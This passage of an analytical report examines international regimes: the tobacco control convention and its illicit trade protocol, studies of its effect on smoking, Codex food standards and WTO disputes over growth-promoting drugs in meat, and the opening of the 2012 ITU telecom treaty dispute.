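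5. A party that finds suspicious packs can send an enquiry to other parties through a global information-sharing focal point at the secretariat.

If customs officers find cigarettes meant for sale in another country, the record of the last buyer shows roughly where they left the legal trade.

The national steps have advanced further than the international one. Of the 69 parties that had to report in 2025, 46 did so, according to the WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Global progress in implementation of the Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade* (2025). Seventy per cent of these put some kind of marking on cigarette packs, and 91 per cent of that group gave each pack a unique identifier, which comes to about 29 parties, or fewer than half of those that had to report. Only 41 per cent of the reporting parties had shared enforcement information with other countries. There were some concrete results, such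 as a large fine in Nigeria after an investigation of British American Tobacco's local business.

The global focal point opened in September 2023, almost exactly on its five-year deadline, but only as an interim system in which officials exchange information by hand through encrypted messages. In July 2025 governments were still naming the people who would administer it, so the WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Global information-sharing focal point* (2025) contains no figures on its use. The parties noted this report at their November 2025 meeting and closed the item, according to the WHO FCTC Secretariat's journal of the meeting.

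Even a working tracking system may not be enough to stop illegal trade. The EU has had one for cigarettes since 2019 and extended it to all tobacco products in May 2024. *EU Is Failing To Stem Illegal Tobacco Trade And Rising Health Risks* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that the EU's own auditors concluded in 2026 that fragmented enforcement and uncoordinated policies were failing to stem the illegal trade. The convention has no comparable auditors. *A wake-up call for the EU* (Joossens and Roman, 2026) recalls that in 1994 the same audit institution criticised EU subsidies for tobacco growing, which the EU began to phase out a decade later.

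The protocol's largest weakness is its small membership. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol To Eliminate Illicit Trade In Tobacco Products* lists 73 parties in 2026, about two fifths of the convention's total. None of the five countries where people smoke the most cigarettes (China, Russia, the United States, Japan and Indonesia) is a party. China signed in January 2013 but has not ratified. *Effects of global and domestic tobacco control policies on cigarette consumption* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) estimates that China alone accounts for 44 per cent of the world's cigarette consumption. The protocol is the strictest part of the tobacco regime, but it almost certainly covers less than half of the world's smoking.

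### The convention in court

The convention has also gained force through lawsuits, usually ones brought by tobacco companies. In 2010 companies in the Philip Morris group brought a claim against Uruguay under its investment treaty with Switzerland. Uruguay had raised the size of packet warnings from 50 to 80 per cent and limited each brand to one variety, so that smokers would not mistake lighter-coloured packs for safer cigarettes. Philip Morris argued that these rules destroyed the value of its trademarks and eventually sought about $22 million. Uruguay considered easing the rules before Michael Bloomberg's foundation offered to help pay for its defence.

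The arbitrators dismissed every claim in July 2016 and ordered the companies to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's costs, though one of the three partly dissented. They accepted a written submission from the WHO and the convention's secretariat. They also reasoned that Uruguay did not need to do its own studies before acting, because the convention and its guidelines already supplied the evidence. This helps small countries that could not easily produce such research themselves.

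Australia introduced plain packaging in December 2012, requiring cigarettes to be sold in drab packs without logos and with the brand name in a standard typeface. The guidelines on Articles 11 and 13 had recommended that parties consider this measure, but the convention itself does not mention it. Tobacco companies lost a constitutional challenge in Australia's High Court. Philip Morris's Hong Kong company then lost an investment claim because it had acquired its Australian business after the dispute had become foreseeable.

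Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia challenged Australia's plain packaging law at the World Trade Organization, and tobacco companies helped pay some of the complainants' legal costs. A WTO panel found for Australia in 2018, and the Appellate Body upheld the result in 2020. The panel concluded that plain packaging helped reduce smoking and restricted trade no more than necessary. It declined to treat the convention's guidelines as an international standard, which would have given Australia's law a legal presumption in its favour, much like the one that WTO law attaches to food standards. The panel used the guidelines only as further factual support for its conclusion that the law was justified.

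Both cases protected governments that already wanted to act. In the Netherlands, the convention forced a reluctant government to change course. It had exempted small cafés from the smoking ban, and an association of non-smokers sued. In 2014 the Dutch Supreme Court held that Article 8 applied directly in national law and struck down the exemption. The convention itself provides no such remedy. The case depended on the Dutch constitution letting citizens rely on treaties in court, which many countries do not allow.

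The companies still benefited from suing, because New Zealand's government announced in 2013 that it would wait for the outcome of the Australian litigation before bringing plain packaging into force. A poorer country without an outside donor might have given up.

### Has the convention reduced smoking?

Studies of the convention's effect have reached opposite conclusions, partly because they test different things. Gravely and colleagues tested the measures, asking whether countries that brought more of the five to the top grade between 2007 and 2014 had larger falls in smoking between 2005 and 2015. Average smoking prevalence fell from 24.7 to 22.2 per cent. Each additional top-grade measure was associated with a further fall of 1.57 percentage points, or 0.94 points after adjustment for region, income and membership of the convention.

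These results support the policies and fit a larger body of national research. But governments that pass strict laws often have voters who are already giving up smoking, and a regression of this kind cannot fully separate the effect of the laws from that existing decline. The analysis provides little evidence about the treaty's effect, because a country that adopted the same laws without joining would have counted the same. Three of the seven authors also worked at the WHO, whose modelled estimates they used.

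In *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of the treaty itself, using cigarette consumption figures from 1970 to 2015 for 71 countries that account for more than 95 per cent of cigarettes smoked worldwide. Their main method, interrupted time series analysis, fits a trend to the years before an event and tests whether its level or slope changes afterwards. They found no significant change in the worldwide decline after 2003.

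A second method predicted each country's consumption from its economy, political system, tobacco industry and level of development. By 2008 the average adult was smoking 150 cigarettes a year more than predicted, which was well within the margin of error. Even at the most lenient significance level Hoffman and colleagues used, the gap would have had to reach 238 cigarettes to be statistically significant, so the method could have missed a moderate benefit.

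The worldwide average also combined opposite results in richer and poorer countries. By 2013 the average adult in high-income countries smoked over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than predicted, while the average adult in low- and middle-income countries smoked over 500 more. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that companies may have moved their marketing to countries with weaker rules, in which case the convention could have done some harm. They also mention that rising incomes made cigarettes more affordable, which seems the simpler explanation.

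*Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention* (Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues, 2024) used the same main method and found a benefit. The two studies differ in almost every other choice.

| | Hoffman and colleagues | Paraje and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Cigarettes per adult | Smokers under 25; quitting at ages 45 to 59 |
| Countries | 71, including China | 170, excluding China |
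| Data | Production, trade and sales | National surveys, with modelled figures to fill gaps |
| Start of the effect | Adoption in 2003 | Each country's year of ratification |
| Earlier trend | From 1970 | Ten years before ratification |
| Overall result | No detectable change | 24 million fewer young smokers after ten years |
| High-income countries | Faster decline | Slower decline in young people's smoking |
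| Poorer countries | More smoking than predicted | Faster decline, especially in the poorest |

The results conflict less than they appear to, since both can be true if fewer young people start smoking while existing smokers can afford more cigarettes. Paraje and colleagues object that few countries had ratified in 2003 and that trends from the 1970s are a poor guide to what happened decades later. The first objection carries less weight, since Hoffman and colleagues repeated their analysis using each country's own ratification date and still detected no effect. Leaving out China did not change their worldwide result either.

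A more serious problem is that Paraje and colleagues use smoothed estimates, which can remove the sudden breaks that the method looks for. Hoffman and colleagues had avoided such estimates for this reason. Paraje and colleagues acknowledge the issue and report similar results for 65 countries with better surveys.

The study's estimate is also imprecise, with a confidence interval of 0.4 million to 47.6 million fewer young smokers, and parts of it depend heavily on the projected trend. In the poorest countries, smoking among people under 25 fell only from 8.7 per cent before ratification to 8.2 per cent after it. But the study puts the reduction there at 37 per cent after ten years, mostly because the model projected a steep rise that did not happen.

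Taxes may account for much of the difference between countries. In the 23 countries where tax rose by at least 10 percentage points as a share of the price between 2008 and 2012, youth smoking was 22 per cent below its earlier trend, compared with 7 per cent in the other countries. Paraje and colleagues treat such a tax rise as a sign of a government's general effort and do not claim that it alone caused the fall.

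Together, the studies provide good evidence that strict tobacco policies work, but much weaker evidence that the treaty itself lowered smoking worldwide. Because nearly every state has joined the treaty, there is almost no comparison group, so better data may not settle the question.

### Industry influence and the 2025 conference

The Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index, published by a network of campaign groups, tries to measure how well governments follow the Article 5.3 guidelines. Local groups score their own government using public evidence of conduct such as unnecessary meetings with tobacco companies, tax breaks for them, and former officials taking industry jobs. A higher score means more interference. The 2023 edition covered 90 countries, and the worst score went to the Dominican Republic, one of the states that had challenged Australia's packaging law. The index is probably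 more useful for following one country over time than for ranking countries, because an open government leaves more evidence than a secretive one, and the scorers oppose the industry.

The convention's eleventh conference, COP11, met in Geneva from 17 to 22 November 2025, and 160 parties attended. Tobacco Tactics' *Interference around COP 11 & MOP 4* reports that British American Tobacco and Philip Morris International had earlier attended a meeting the Honduran government called to coordinate its position. In Brazil, a tobacco industry union lobbied the national commission that carries out the convention. Brazilian politicians and industry representatives then travelled to Geneva, where they could not enter the sessions but met Brazil's ambassador several times. Gan Quan of the health organisation Vital Strategies described the make-up of delegations as "a bit out of control" (Sassmannshausen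 2025, *‘Unprecedented Levels of Industry Interference’ Stalls Decisions on New Tobacco Products*).

The conference took 14 decisions, which WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Decisions* (2025) lists. Nine dealt with housekeeping, such as the agenda, the budget and the next meeting. The other five concerned tobacco policy:

- on liability, parties should consider strengthening the ways of holding the industry legally responsible for harm;
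- on the environment, they should consider regulating the parts of tobacco and nicotine products that cause pollution;
- on "forward-looking measures", which go beyond what the convention requires, they should consider options such as a ban on sales to anyone born after a certain year;
- on money, they should raise funds at home for tobacco control;
- on United Nations premises, there should be a complete ban on using or selling tobacco and nicotine products.

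The campaign group ASH noted in its *COP11 Synopsis* (2025) that all its priorities had passed, but most of the wording only invites governments to consider measures. An expert group had supplied 30 recommendations on liability, and the COP invited parties to consider those too. The liability clause had been one of the weakest in the 2003 text, and 22 years later the parties were still unwilling to turn it into a duty.

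Stricter proposals failed. Delegates did not support a ban on plastic cigarette filters, which are among the most common litter on beaches. Work on disclosing product contents went to an informal consultation group instead of a formal working group. Delegates argued longest over e-cigarettes, heated tobacco and other new nicotine products. Brazil proposed encouraging parties to take further measures against nicotine addiction, while Saint Kitts and Nevis offered a text closer to the industry's view. After many hours without consensus, delegates postponed the matter to the next conference, in Yerevan in 2027.

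The convention permits a three-quarters majority to adopt protocols and amendments when every effort at consensus has failed. But the parties have kept to consensus on contested matters, so a small group of states can delay decisions. Even if a vote to amend the convention succeeded, the amendment would bind only the parties that accept it.

### The dispute over harm reduction

Critics argue that keeping companies out of the COP has also kept out evidence about less harmful products. Most of the danger of smoking comes from burning tobacco, so a smoker who switches entirely to e-cigarettes or nicotine pouches probably avoids most of it. Article 1 of the convention includes "harm reduction strategies" in its definition of tobacco control. The critics say the COP nonetheless treats these products mainly as a threat, and meets without their users or much of the press. At COP10, in February 2024,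 Saint Kitts and Nevis proposed a working group on harm reduction, which supporters described as a fact-finding exercise.

Many of the organisations making this case have a financial interest in it. Tobacco Tactics, which is run by researchers who oppose the industry, traced several of the links:

- Knowledge-Action-Change, which publishes reports on harm reduction, receives grants from Global Action to End Smoking, a body that operates on money from Philip Morris International;
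- the World Vapers' Alliance receives money from the Consumer Choice Center, which has taken tobacco industry funding;
- the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British think tank whose staff attacked the conference in the press, has received money from tobacco companies.

Growers' associations in Brazil, India and the Philippines made a separate complaint, that delegates were deciding on farmers' livelihoods without hearing them.

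These interests do not make the scientific argument wrong, and people without industry money support it too. Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, has found that nicotine e-cigarettes help more smokers quit than patches or gum do. Britain and New Zealand have encouraged smokers to switch to vaping.

Supporters of the exclusion reply that the companies have made similar promises before. For decades they sold "light" and "mild" cigarettes to people worried about their health, and the convention had to deal with those labels. Supporters also point to flavours and bright colours that attract teenagers who have never smoked, for whom e-cigarettes reduce no harm. Article 5.3 targets commercial interests in policymaking and does not stop a delegation from reading a published trial or proposing a text based on one, as Saint Kitts and Nevis did.

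The reply is convincing about the companies and less so about independent researchers and smokers. So much of the harm reduction movement receives company money that delegates find it hard to tell who speaks independently. The campaigners' "Dirty Ashtray" award, which Saint Kitts and Nevis received at COP11, also makes it harder to side with an argument the industry uses. The COP might do better to commission its own review of the evidence, with strict rules on conflicts of interest, though the parties would still have to agree on what to do about the findings.

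## Food standards, contested votes and trade law

The WTO panel that upheld Australia's plain packaging declined to give the tobacco guidelines a legal status that food standards already have. The Codex Alimentarius Commission (Codex), which FAO and the WHO set up in 1963, writes those standards. It has 189 members and aims to protect consumers' health and ensure fair practices in the food trade. Its standards are recommendations, and for three decades governments could ignore them without consequence. Since 1995 trade law has attached consequences to some departures from them, and governments have fought harder over their content.

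### How Codex makes a standard

Committees do most of the drafting. Some cover subjects that concern many foods, such as labelling or pesticide residues, while others cover one type of food or one region. One government hosts and chairs each committee and pays for its meetings. The United States has chaired the committee on residues of veterinary drugs, where most of the disputes about meat began.

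Codex separates scientific advice from decisions by governments. For food additives and veterinary drugs, the advice comes from the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), whose members the two organisations choose for their expertise. When JECFA reviews a veterinary drug, it first estimates an acceptable daily intake, the amount per kilogram of body weight that a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk. It then uses data on how much meat people eat to propose maximum residue limits, the highest concentrations of the drug allowed in muscle, liver, kidney or fat. Governments decide whether to adopt these limits, but Codex does not decide whether farmers may use the drug at all (Alemanno and Capodieci, 2012, *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance*).

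The procedure has eight steps, which Lin (2013), in *Scientification of Politics or Politicization of Science*, describes in detail:

1. A committee or a member government proposes new work. The Commission, in which every member has a seat, decides whether to begin and which committee will do it.
2. Experts assess the risk, and their advice forms the basis of a first draft.
3. The secretariat sends the draft to governments, industry and campaign groups for comment.
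4. The committee considers the comments and amends the draft.
5. The Commission adopts the text as a draft standard.
6. The secretariat sends it out for a second round of comments.
7. The committee amends it again if necessary.
8. The Commission adopts the text as a Codex standard, drops it or holds it over.

A two-thirds vote lets the Commission skip the second round. A simple majority is enough to adopt a standard at Step 8, but members customarily decide by consensus. No rule defines consensus, so committee chairs have considerable power over when a text moves on. A text can also wait at Step 8 indefinitely. Limits for bovine somatotropin (bST), a hormone that makes cows give more milk, reached that step in 1995. After a third JECFA assessment and a long debate, the Commission left them there again in 2015, according to DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard*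 (2015). Canada has supported the limits at Codex while banning the hormone on its own farms.

Most of the Commission's work is far less contentious. In 2012 it adopted more than 270 pesticide limits and over 150 provisions on food additives. In 2021 it adopted over 400 pesticide limits, a record according to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2021).

### Companies inside the delegations

The tobacco convention requires its parties to protect policy from the tobacco industry. Codex has no such rule, and companies take part openly. They can sit on a national delegation if the government invites them, attend through an international trade association with observer status, or supply data for the experts to review. A British minister told Parliament that there were no rules on the composition of national delegations (Hansard, 1993).

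The best-known count of industry participants in Codex committees comes from *Cracking the Codex*, a report for the National Food Alliance, a British coalition of campaign groups. It covered every committee that met between 1989 and 1991. According to Avery (1993) in *Diet for a Corporate Planet*, 26 per cent of all participants represented industry, and the share was higher on more controversial subjects.

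| Committee | Participants from industry |
|---|---|
| All committees | 26% |
| Pesticide residues | 33% |
| Food additives and contaminants | 41% |
| Nutrition and special dietary uses, which covers infant formula | 47% |

Of the 660 industry representatives who attended, 445, about two thirds, were members of national delegations. Among the non-governmental members of those delegations, 81 per cent came from industry and 1 per cent from public interest groups. Nestlé had 30 staff on delegations over the period, while only 22 of the 105 participating countries sent more than 30 people.

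The campaigners who made this count wanted to reform Codex, but the official records show the same pattern. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *List of Participants* for the 1995 session includes seven Belgian delegates, three of whom worked for Nestlé, Danone and the bakery supplier Puratos. Germany and Egypt each brought someone from Coca-Cola.

The practice has continued. The US delegation in 2012 included 8 non-governmental advisers alongside 13 from government. Smythe (2024) observed Codex meetings and interviewed negotiators for *Industrial meat in Canada, growth promoters, and the struggle over international food*, and found that the United States and Canada had both brought cattle producers' associations and that the United States had also brought drug companies. HealthforAnimals, the trade association of veterinary drug makers, had 19 representatives at the 2021 meeting of the veterinary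 drugs committee. Consumer groups may also attend as observers, but they have less money for travel and staff and can follow fewer committees.

Industry's defenders say companies employ many of the people who understand the products. A US official who led his country's delegation on veterinary drugs told Avery that the scientists were there for their expertise and "just happen to be from industry". A Nestlé spokesperson contrasted qualified company staff with the "self-appointed ayatollahs of the food sector". The argument has some merit, but expertise alone does not explain why public interest groups, which also had scientists, supplied one in a hundred of the outsiders on delegations.

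Attendance figures are a poor measure of influence, since a company adviser may sit silently behind an official who has already decided. Supplying data probably gives companies more influence than attending. An official of the European pesticide makers' association said that industry provided "almost all the data used" by the expert panel on pesticide residues. Even if the experts are independent of the companies, the companies largely determine what evidence they see. The food policy scholar Erik Millstone, whom Avery also interviewed, argued that even perfect data could not settle how much risk is acceptable, because that is a social question.

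Disputes over infant formula show that agreement can be slow even when many industry representatives attend. The nutrition committee took more than ten years to revise the standard for follow-up formula, the milk products sold for older babies and toddlers. When the Commission adopted it in 2023, the EU, the United States, Switzerland and others recorded reservations, according to Leprêtre (2024), a food regulation specialist. The reservations concerned, among other things, the standard's references to World Health Assembly texts and whether these products count as breast-milk substitutes.

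### How trade law gave the standards weight

Before 1995 a government that disliked a draft Codex standard had little reason to block it, because it could let the standard pass and declare that it would not apply it. By the early 1990s Codex had set standards for 230 foods, but few members had adopted them widely.

The WTO's Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, which covers food safety and animal and plant health, changed this when it took effect in January 1995. Its negotiators worried that governments would protect their farmers by inventing health rules as tariffs fell, and they wanted an objective test of which rules were genuine. The agreement works as follows:

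1. It requires members to base their food safety measures on international standards where these exist, and it names Codex as the source of those standards.
2. If a national measure conforms to the Codex standard, the agreement treats it as necessary to protect health and presumes it lawful.
3. A government may choose a stricter measure, but it needs a scientific justification that rests on an assessment of the risk.
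4. An exporting country that thinks a measure fails these conditions can bring a case at the WTO. If it wins and the other government does not change the measure, the WTO can authorise it to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on that government's exports.

Suppose Codex sets a limit of 10 micrograms per kilogram for a drug in beef.

| National limit | Position under the agreement |
|---|---|
| 10 micrograms | Presumed lawful |
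| Zero | Open to challenge unless a risk assessment supports it |
| 50 micrograms, or no limit | No exporter has a reason to complain |

The standard therefore gives legal protection to governments that follow it and makes it harder for governments to regulate more strictly, but it puts no direct pressure on those that do less. According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's session report, a WTO representative later told the Commission that governments could have to justify stricter rules if another member challenged them, even where no Codex text existed. At the same session, some delegations wanted to change the title of a text to avoid unexpected consequences at the WTO.

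In a 2002 case about sardine labelling, the WTO's Appellate Body held that it did not have to examine how Codex had adopted the standard in question. The case arose under a different WTO agreement from the one on food safety, but Alemanno and Capodieci see good reasons to apply its conclusion there too. On that view, a standard that passes by one vote has the same legal effect as one that every member supports.

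### The hormones dispute

The first major test concerned hormones that make cattle grow faster, which farmers in the United States and Canada had used for decades. In Europe, studies linking them to cancer and early puberty led to consumer boycotts. The European Community, which later became part of the EU, restricted them in 1981 and extended the ban in 1988 to all growth-promoting uses and to imported meat, although its own expert study had supported some exemptions. The ban also served a commercial purpose, because Europe had a surplus of meat and its governments did not want their farmers to compete with cheaper hormone-treated imports.

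Codex voted twice on limits for these hormones. In July 1991 the Commission decided not to set limits for four of them, although JECFA and the veterinary drugs committee had both found them safe under specified conditions of use. Resources' *Implications of the hormone controversy for international food safety standards* notes that the draft trade agreement had already named Codex as a source of scientific advice. Governments therefore knew in 1991 that a Codex limit might soon have legal effect.

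In July 1995, six months after the agreement took effect, the Commission reversed itself and adopted limits for five hormones. Bevilaqua notes in *The Codex Alimentarius Commission and its Influence on European and National Food* that the vote was secret. It passed by 33 to 29, with 7 abstentions, according to Earthjustice's *European Ban on Hormone-Treated Beef Violates World Trade Organization*. That October, a British minister told Parliament that the limits did not bind Codex members and that the European ban remained in place. The United States opened a WTO case on 26 January 1996, and Canada soon followed.

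A WTO panel ruled against the ban in August 1997 on three grounds:

- the Community had not based it on a risk assessment;
- the Community treated substances that posed the same risk inconsistently;
- the Community had not based it on the Codex standards.

In January 1998 the Appellate Body overturned two of these findings and upheld only the first, with qualifications, according to a University of Reading summary. Earthjustice, an American environmental law group, had read the panel's ruling to mean that countries must adopt Codex standards in most situations. But after the appeal, a government could still set stricter standards than Codex recommends if a risk assessment supported them. Europe lost because it lacked an adequate risk assessment for these hormones.

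The ban did not change. The WTO authorised retaliation in 1999, and the sanctions stayed in place for years while Europe looked for better scientific support for its rules. The United States and Canada eventually lifted their sanctions in return for a larger duty-free quota for beef from cattle raised without hormones. The science remains unsettled. A review of sixty years of research, which Smythe quotes, found contradictory results on whether hormone residues harm people.

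The WTO ruled for the complainants and authorized a penalty, but it could not make Europe accept the meat. Exporters gained some access to the European market only by producing the kind of meat Europe had wanted from the start. Europe's economy was large enough to absorb the penalty and keep a popular policy.

### Ractopamine, 2012

Ractopamine is a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle put on muscle instead of fat. It works only if farmers feed it until shortly before slaughter, so some remains in the meat. The EU banned drugs of this type in 1996, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved ractopamine for pigs in 1999. JECFA assessed it in 2004, 2006 and 2010 and proposed residue limits each time.

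The Commission debated those limits every year from 2008 without agreement. In 2011 some members tried to force a decision, but the Commission voted 68 to 59 against holding a vote. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) describes what happened when delegates met again in Rome in July 2012. After a round of statements showed that no positions had changed, Ghana asked for a vote and the EU asked for a secret ballot. Members approved the secret ballot by 92 to 41, then agreed by 68 to 64 to vote on the limits. On 5 July they adopted the limits by 69 to 67, with 7 abstentions. The 69 governments in favour made up little more than a third of the membership.

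WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012) lists the main limits as 10 micrograms per kilogram in muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney. American law allowed 30 in beef muscle and 50 in pork, so legal American pork could contain five times the Codex limit for muscle.

The countries in favour were mostly meat exporters that allowed the drug, led by the United States, Canada and Brazil. The Cattle Site's *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Residue Levels for Beef* (2012) also names Costa Rica, Ghana and the Philippines. The EU, China and Russia led the opposition. Each EU government has one vote, so the EU accounted for up to 27 of the 67 votes against. Smythe estimates that the EU and China together ate 70 per cent of the world's pork, so the losing side included most of the market the exporters hoped to reach.

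The two camps disagreed about the science and about whether science should decide the matter. In 2009 the European Food Safety Authority strongly criticised the data and methods behind JECFA's acceptable daily intake, on which the limits for every tissue depend. China pointed out that Chinese diets include organs, where the drug concentrates. At the limits, kidney contains nine times as much ractopamine as the same weight of muscle. JECFA had also not finished its work on lung tissue. The United States replied that several JECFA reviews had settled the remaining scientific questions and that most of the opposition concerned consumer preferences.

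Animal welfare was also at issue. The US regulator had received reports of trembling, broken limbs and deaths in more pigs for ractopamine than for any other veterinary drug, though it said the reports did not prove that the drug was the cause, according to Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork*. A 2001 Codex statement lets members consider "other legitimate factors" relevant to consumers' health and fair trade. The EU and its allies thought these included animal welfare and public concern. The exporters considered both to be disguised protectionism and outside Codex's remit.

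The EU and eight other countries recorded reservations. According to the pig-farming website 3tres3 (2012), EU ministers formally expressed regret in October that a two-vote majority had adopted an international standard. The United States welcomed the limits but said votes should be a rare exception.

Alemanno and Capodieci, writing a month after the vote, expected the new standard to start another endless transatlantic trade dispute, which the exporters would probably win. Nobody brought a case. Smythe argues this was because the hormones dispute had taught exporters that they could win at the WTO and still not sell any more meat. The EU, China and Russia kept their bans, and producers adapted. Canada set up a certification scheme for ractopamine-free pork that covers feed mills, farms and slaughterhouses, and most pig farmers in western Canada stopped using the drug. Brazil, which had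 voted for the limits, later banned it to protect its exports.

The vote may have mattered more to smaller importers. About six weeks later Taiwan, which had a zero-tolerance policy, gave notice that it planned to allow ractopamine residues in imported beef. The new standard was probably not the only reason, but a small economy that depends on trade is much more vulnerable to a WTO case than the EU is.

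### Zilpaterol, 2023

Zilpaterol belongs to the same family of drugs. In 2012 the EU opposed even asking JECFA to assess it, arguing that an assessment would waste time and money because the EU would block consensus in any case. After FAO's lawyers gave their opinion, the Commission sent the drug to JECFA because it met the usual criteria and members needed predictable procedures.

In 2013 Tyson Foods, a large meat company in the drug's main market, the United States, stopped buying cattle fed on it, citing cases of animals that could hardly walk. Merck, the manufacturer, suspended sales in the United States and Canada and later brought the drug back with changes to the recommended dose. By 2021 the Codex committee accepted that the proposed limits raised no public health concerns, although some members disagreed with JECFA. The committee still could not agree to advance them.

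In November 2022 the Commission voted to adopt the limits at Step 5 but refused to skip straight to Step 8 (University of Reading, 2022). The proposal to skip received 84 votes, which was not enough to pass. Agri-Pulse's *US gets partial victory in vet drug battle with EU, China* reports that India, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, the EU, China and Russia were opposed, while Britain and South Korea abstained.

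When the question came back in November 2023, Britain proposed a footnote under which countries would trade meat produced with the drug only by mutual agreement. China supported it, and it might have made consensus possible. But the legal offices of FAO and the WHO generally advised against footnotes that reflect how members adopted a standard, and some delegations feared that it would create a second class of standards. The footnote might also have made the limits harder to use in a WTO case, which was probably part of its appeal to opponents of the limits. Members then voted by show of hands, 86 to 51 to move the limits to Step 8 and 88 to 49 to adopt them, with 11 abstentions each time.

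| | Hormones, 1995 | Ractopamine, 2012 | Zilpaterol, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 33 | 69 | 88 |
| Against | 29 | 67 | 49 |
| Abstentions | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Share in favour, without abstentions | 53% | 51% | 64% |
| Ballot | Secret | Secret | Show of hands |
| What followed | WTO ruling against the EU, which kept its ban | No WTO case; EU, China and Russia kept their bans | EU said it would refuse the meat |

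The majority was larger partly because the dispute was narrower. Leprêtre reports that members agreed almost unanimously that JECFA's review was sound, although Thailand and others said it covered too few of the tissues people eat. The remaining opposition concerned farming methods more than residues. Some developing countries that did not allow the drug still wanted a limit to check imported meat against. Years of American diplomacy probably helped too. In its *Letter Supporting the Mission of the Codex Alimentarius Commission*, NASDA, the association of US state agriculture departments, credits that diplomacy with building coalitions of like-minded members.

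The opponents did not accept the result as legitimate. China called it the second "failure of Codex", and Russia said it deeply regretted the lack of consensus, according to Food Safety News' *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter* (2023).

### Penalties in one direction

Codex has no inspectors, no procedure for finding that a member has ignored a standard, and no penalty for members that do. It relies on national food inspectors for verification and on the WTO for enforcement. Its 2023 guidelines on remote audits, for example, advise national authorities on how to run inspections by video and do not provide for any by Codex.

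That enforcement makes Codex unusual among bodies that write recommendations, but it works mainly against rules stricter than the standard. Consumers whose government sets no limit on a dangerous residue cannot bring a WTO case. The tobacco convention has the opposite design, since its parties commit to minimum measures and may always do more.

Food standards put some indirect pressure on lax countries. An importing government that adopts the Codex limit can, with little legal risk, turn away shipments that exceed it, which gives exporters a reason to meet the standard. Poorer countries gain the most from this, because they can use JECFA's risk assessments instead of paying for their own. But the pressure applies only to exports, so a country can grow clean food for export and sell contaminated food at home without breaking any trade rule.

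Importing governments imposed the strictest checks in the meat disputes. Russia and other buyers, which had voted against the Codex standard, required Canadian exporters to supply a veterinary certificate and an official guarantee that their pork contained no ractopamine. This was more proof than the standard required.

Underdal's law describes this system poorly. The least enthusiastic governments did not set the terms of the hormone, ractopamine or zilpaterol limits, because a simple majority could adopt them. Gilligan's remark that an outvoted state can refuse to sign does not quite fit either. A government that loses a vote at Codex need not apply the standard, but it can escape the standard's effect in trade law only by leaving the WTO. This constrains it more than the tobacco convention constrains a party that dislikes a guideline. In practice, the strength of the constraint depends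 on the size of the government's market. Europe could withstand losing the hormones case, and China could refuse ractopamine without facing a case.

This legal weight has brought more conflict to Codex. *The Ractopamine Dispute in the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (Burkard, 2017) describes a club of senior food officials who once worked by consensus but after 1995 increasingly decided by majority under the threat of trade disputes. Lin draws a similar contrast and adds that nobody outside Codex reviews whether its procedures were fair. Governments had already seen the draft agreement when they voted on hormones in 1991, so that vote is consistent with this account even though the WTO did not yet exist.

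The legal link cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the Commission still adopts hundreds of limits a year without a vote, and all of them have the same status in trade law. In 2023 it approved every other standard submitted to it. The bitter disputes combined a large export trade with objections that residue data could not resolve, such as whether farmers should use growth drugs at all. Majority voting ended these disputes inside Codex but settled little outside it.

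Codex can tighten its rules more easily than a treaty body can, because a revision needs no ratification. In 2023, for instance, the Commission sharply reduced the permitted uses of several carotenoid food colours. It can also revisit an old limit when new data appear. However, any tighter limit shrinks the safe harbour, so exporters have a reason to resist it, just as governments with bans have a reason to resist a first limit.

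The United States has been the most consistent supporter of limits based only on JECFA's advice, and after the zilpaterol vote the state agriculture departments wrote that US leadership was needed "now more than ever". Any member state of FAO or the WHO can join Codex, so the US decision in January 2025 to leave the WHO does not by itself end its Codex membership.

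## The 2012 telecom treaty that split the ITU's members

Governments that lost votes at Codex could not fully escape the result, because trade law gave its standards legal weight. The ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, had no comparable legal backing when a majority of its members voted to add a contested sentence to a telecommunications treaty in December 2012. Fifty-five governments declined to sign, and the treaty now exists in two versions.

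The ITU has 194 member states and three sectors, which deal with radio, technical standards and development. Its highest decision-making body, the plenipotentiary conference, meets every four years to elect the leadership and adopt a strategy and a financial plan. It can also amend the ITU's two founding treaties. Companies and other organisations can join as sector members, but they attend the plenipotentiary only as observers. According to the Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026), they cannot vote and rarely speak in the main sessions, but they can join smaller meetings and talk to delegations. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes open Internet standards, is itself a sector member.

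### Why states reopened the 1988 regulations

The ITU maintains two sets of binding regulations. The Radio Regulations cover radio frequencies, and the International Telecommunication Regulations cover telephone and similar services between countries. Governments agreed on the telecommunication regulations in Melbourne in 1988 by merging older telegraph and telephone treaties. At the time, most international carriers were state-owned monopolies that carried mostly voice calls.

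Under the 1988 text, the country where a call began paid the country that received it, at a rate the two had agreed. Suppose callers in a rich country make 10 million minutes of calls to a poor country, which makes 4 million minutes of calls back, and the agreed rate is 50 cents a minute. The poor country receives a net $3 million, however little the calls cost to connect. Pepper and Sharp, who worked for the network equipment maker Cisco, explain in their account of the 2012 conference that the rates were often far above cost, so the system subsidized developing countries.

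That income shrank after the United States opted out of the payment system in 1997 and many other countries followed. Internet calls reduced it further. The regulations had always let operators make "special arrangements" outside the normal rules, and the Internet's international connections grew through these arrangements. By 2012 some governments wanted the treaty to keep to broad principles, while others wanted detailed rules for new services, including the Internet.

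### What negotiators removed

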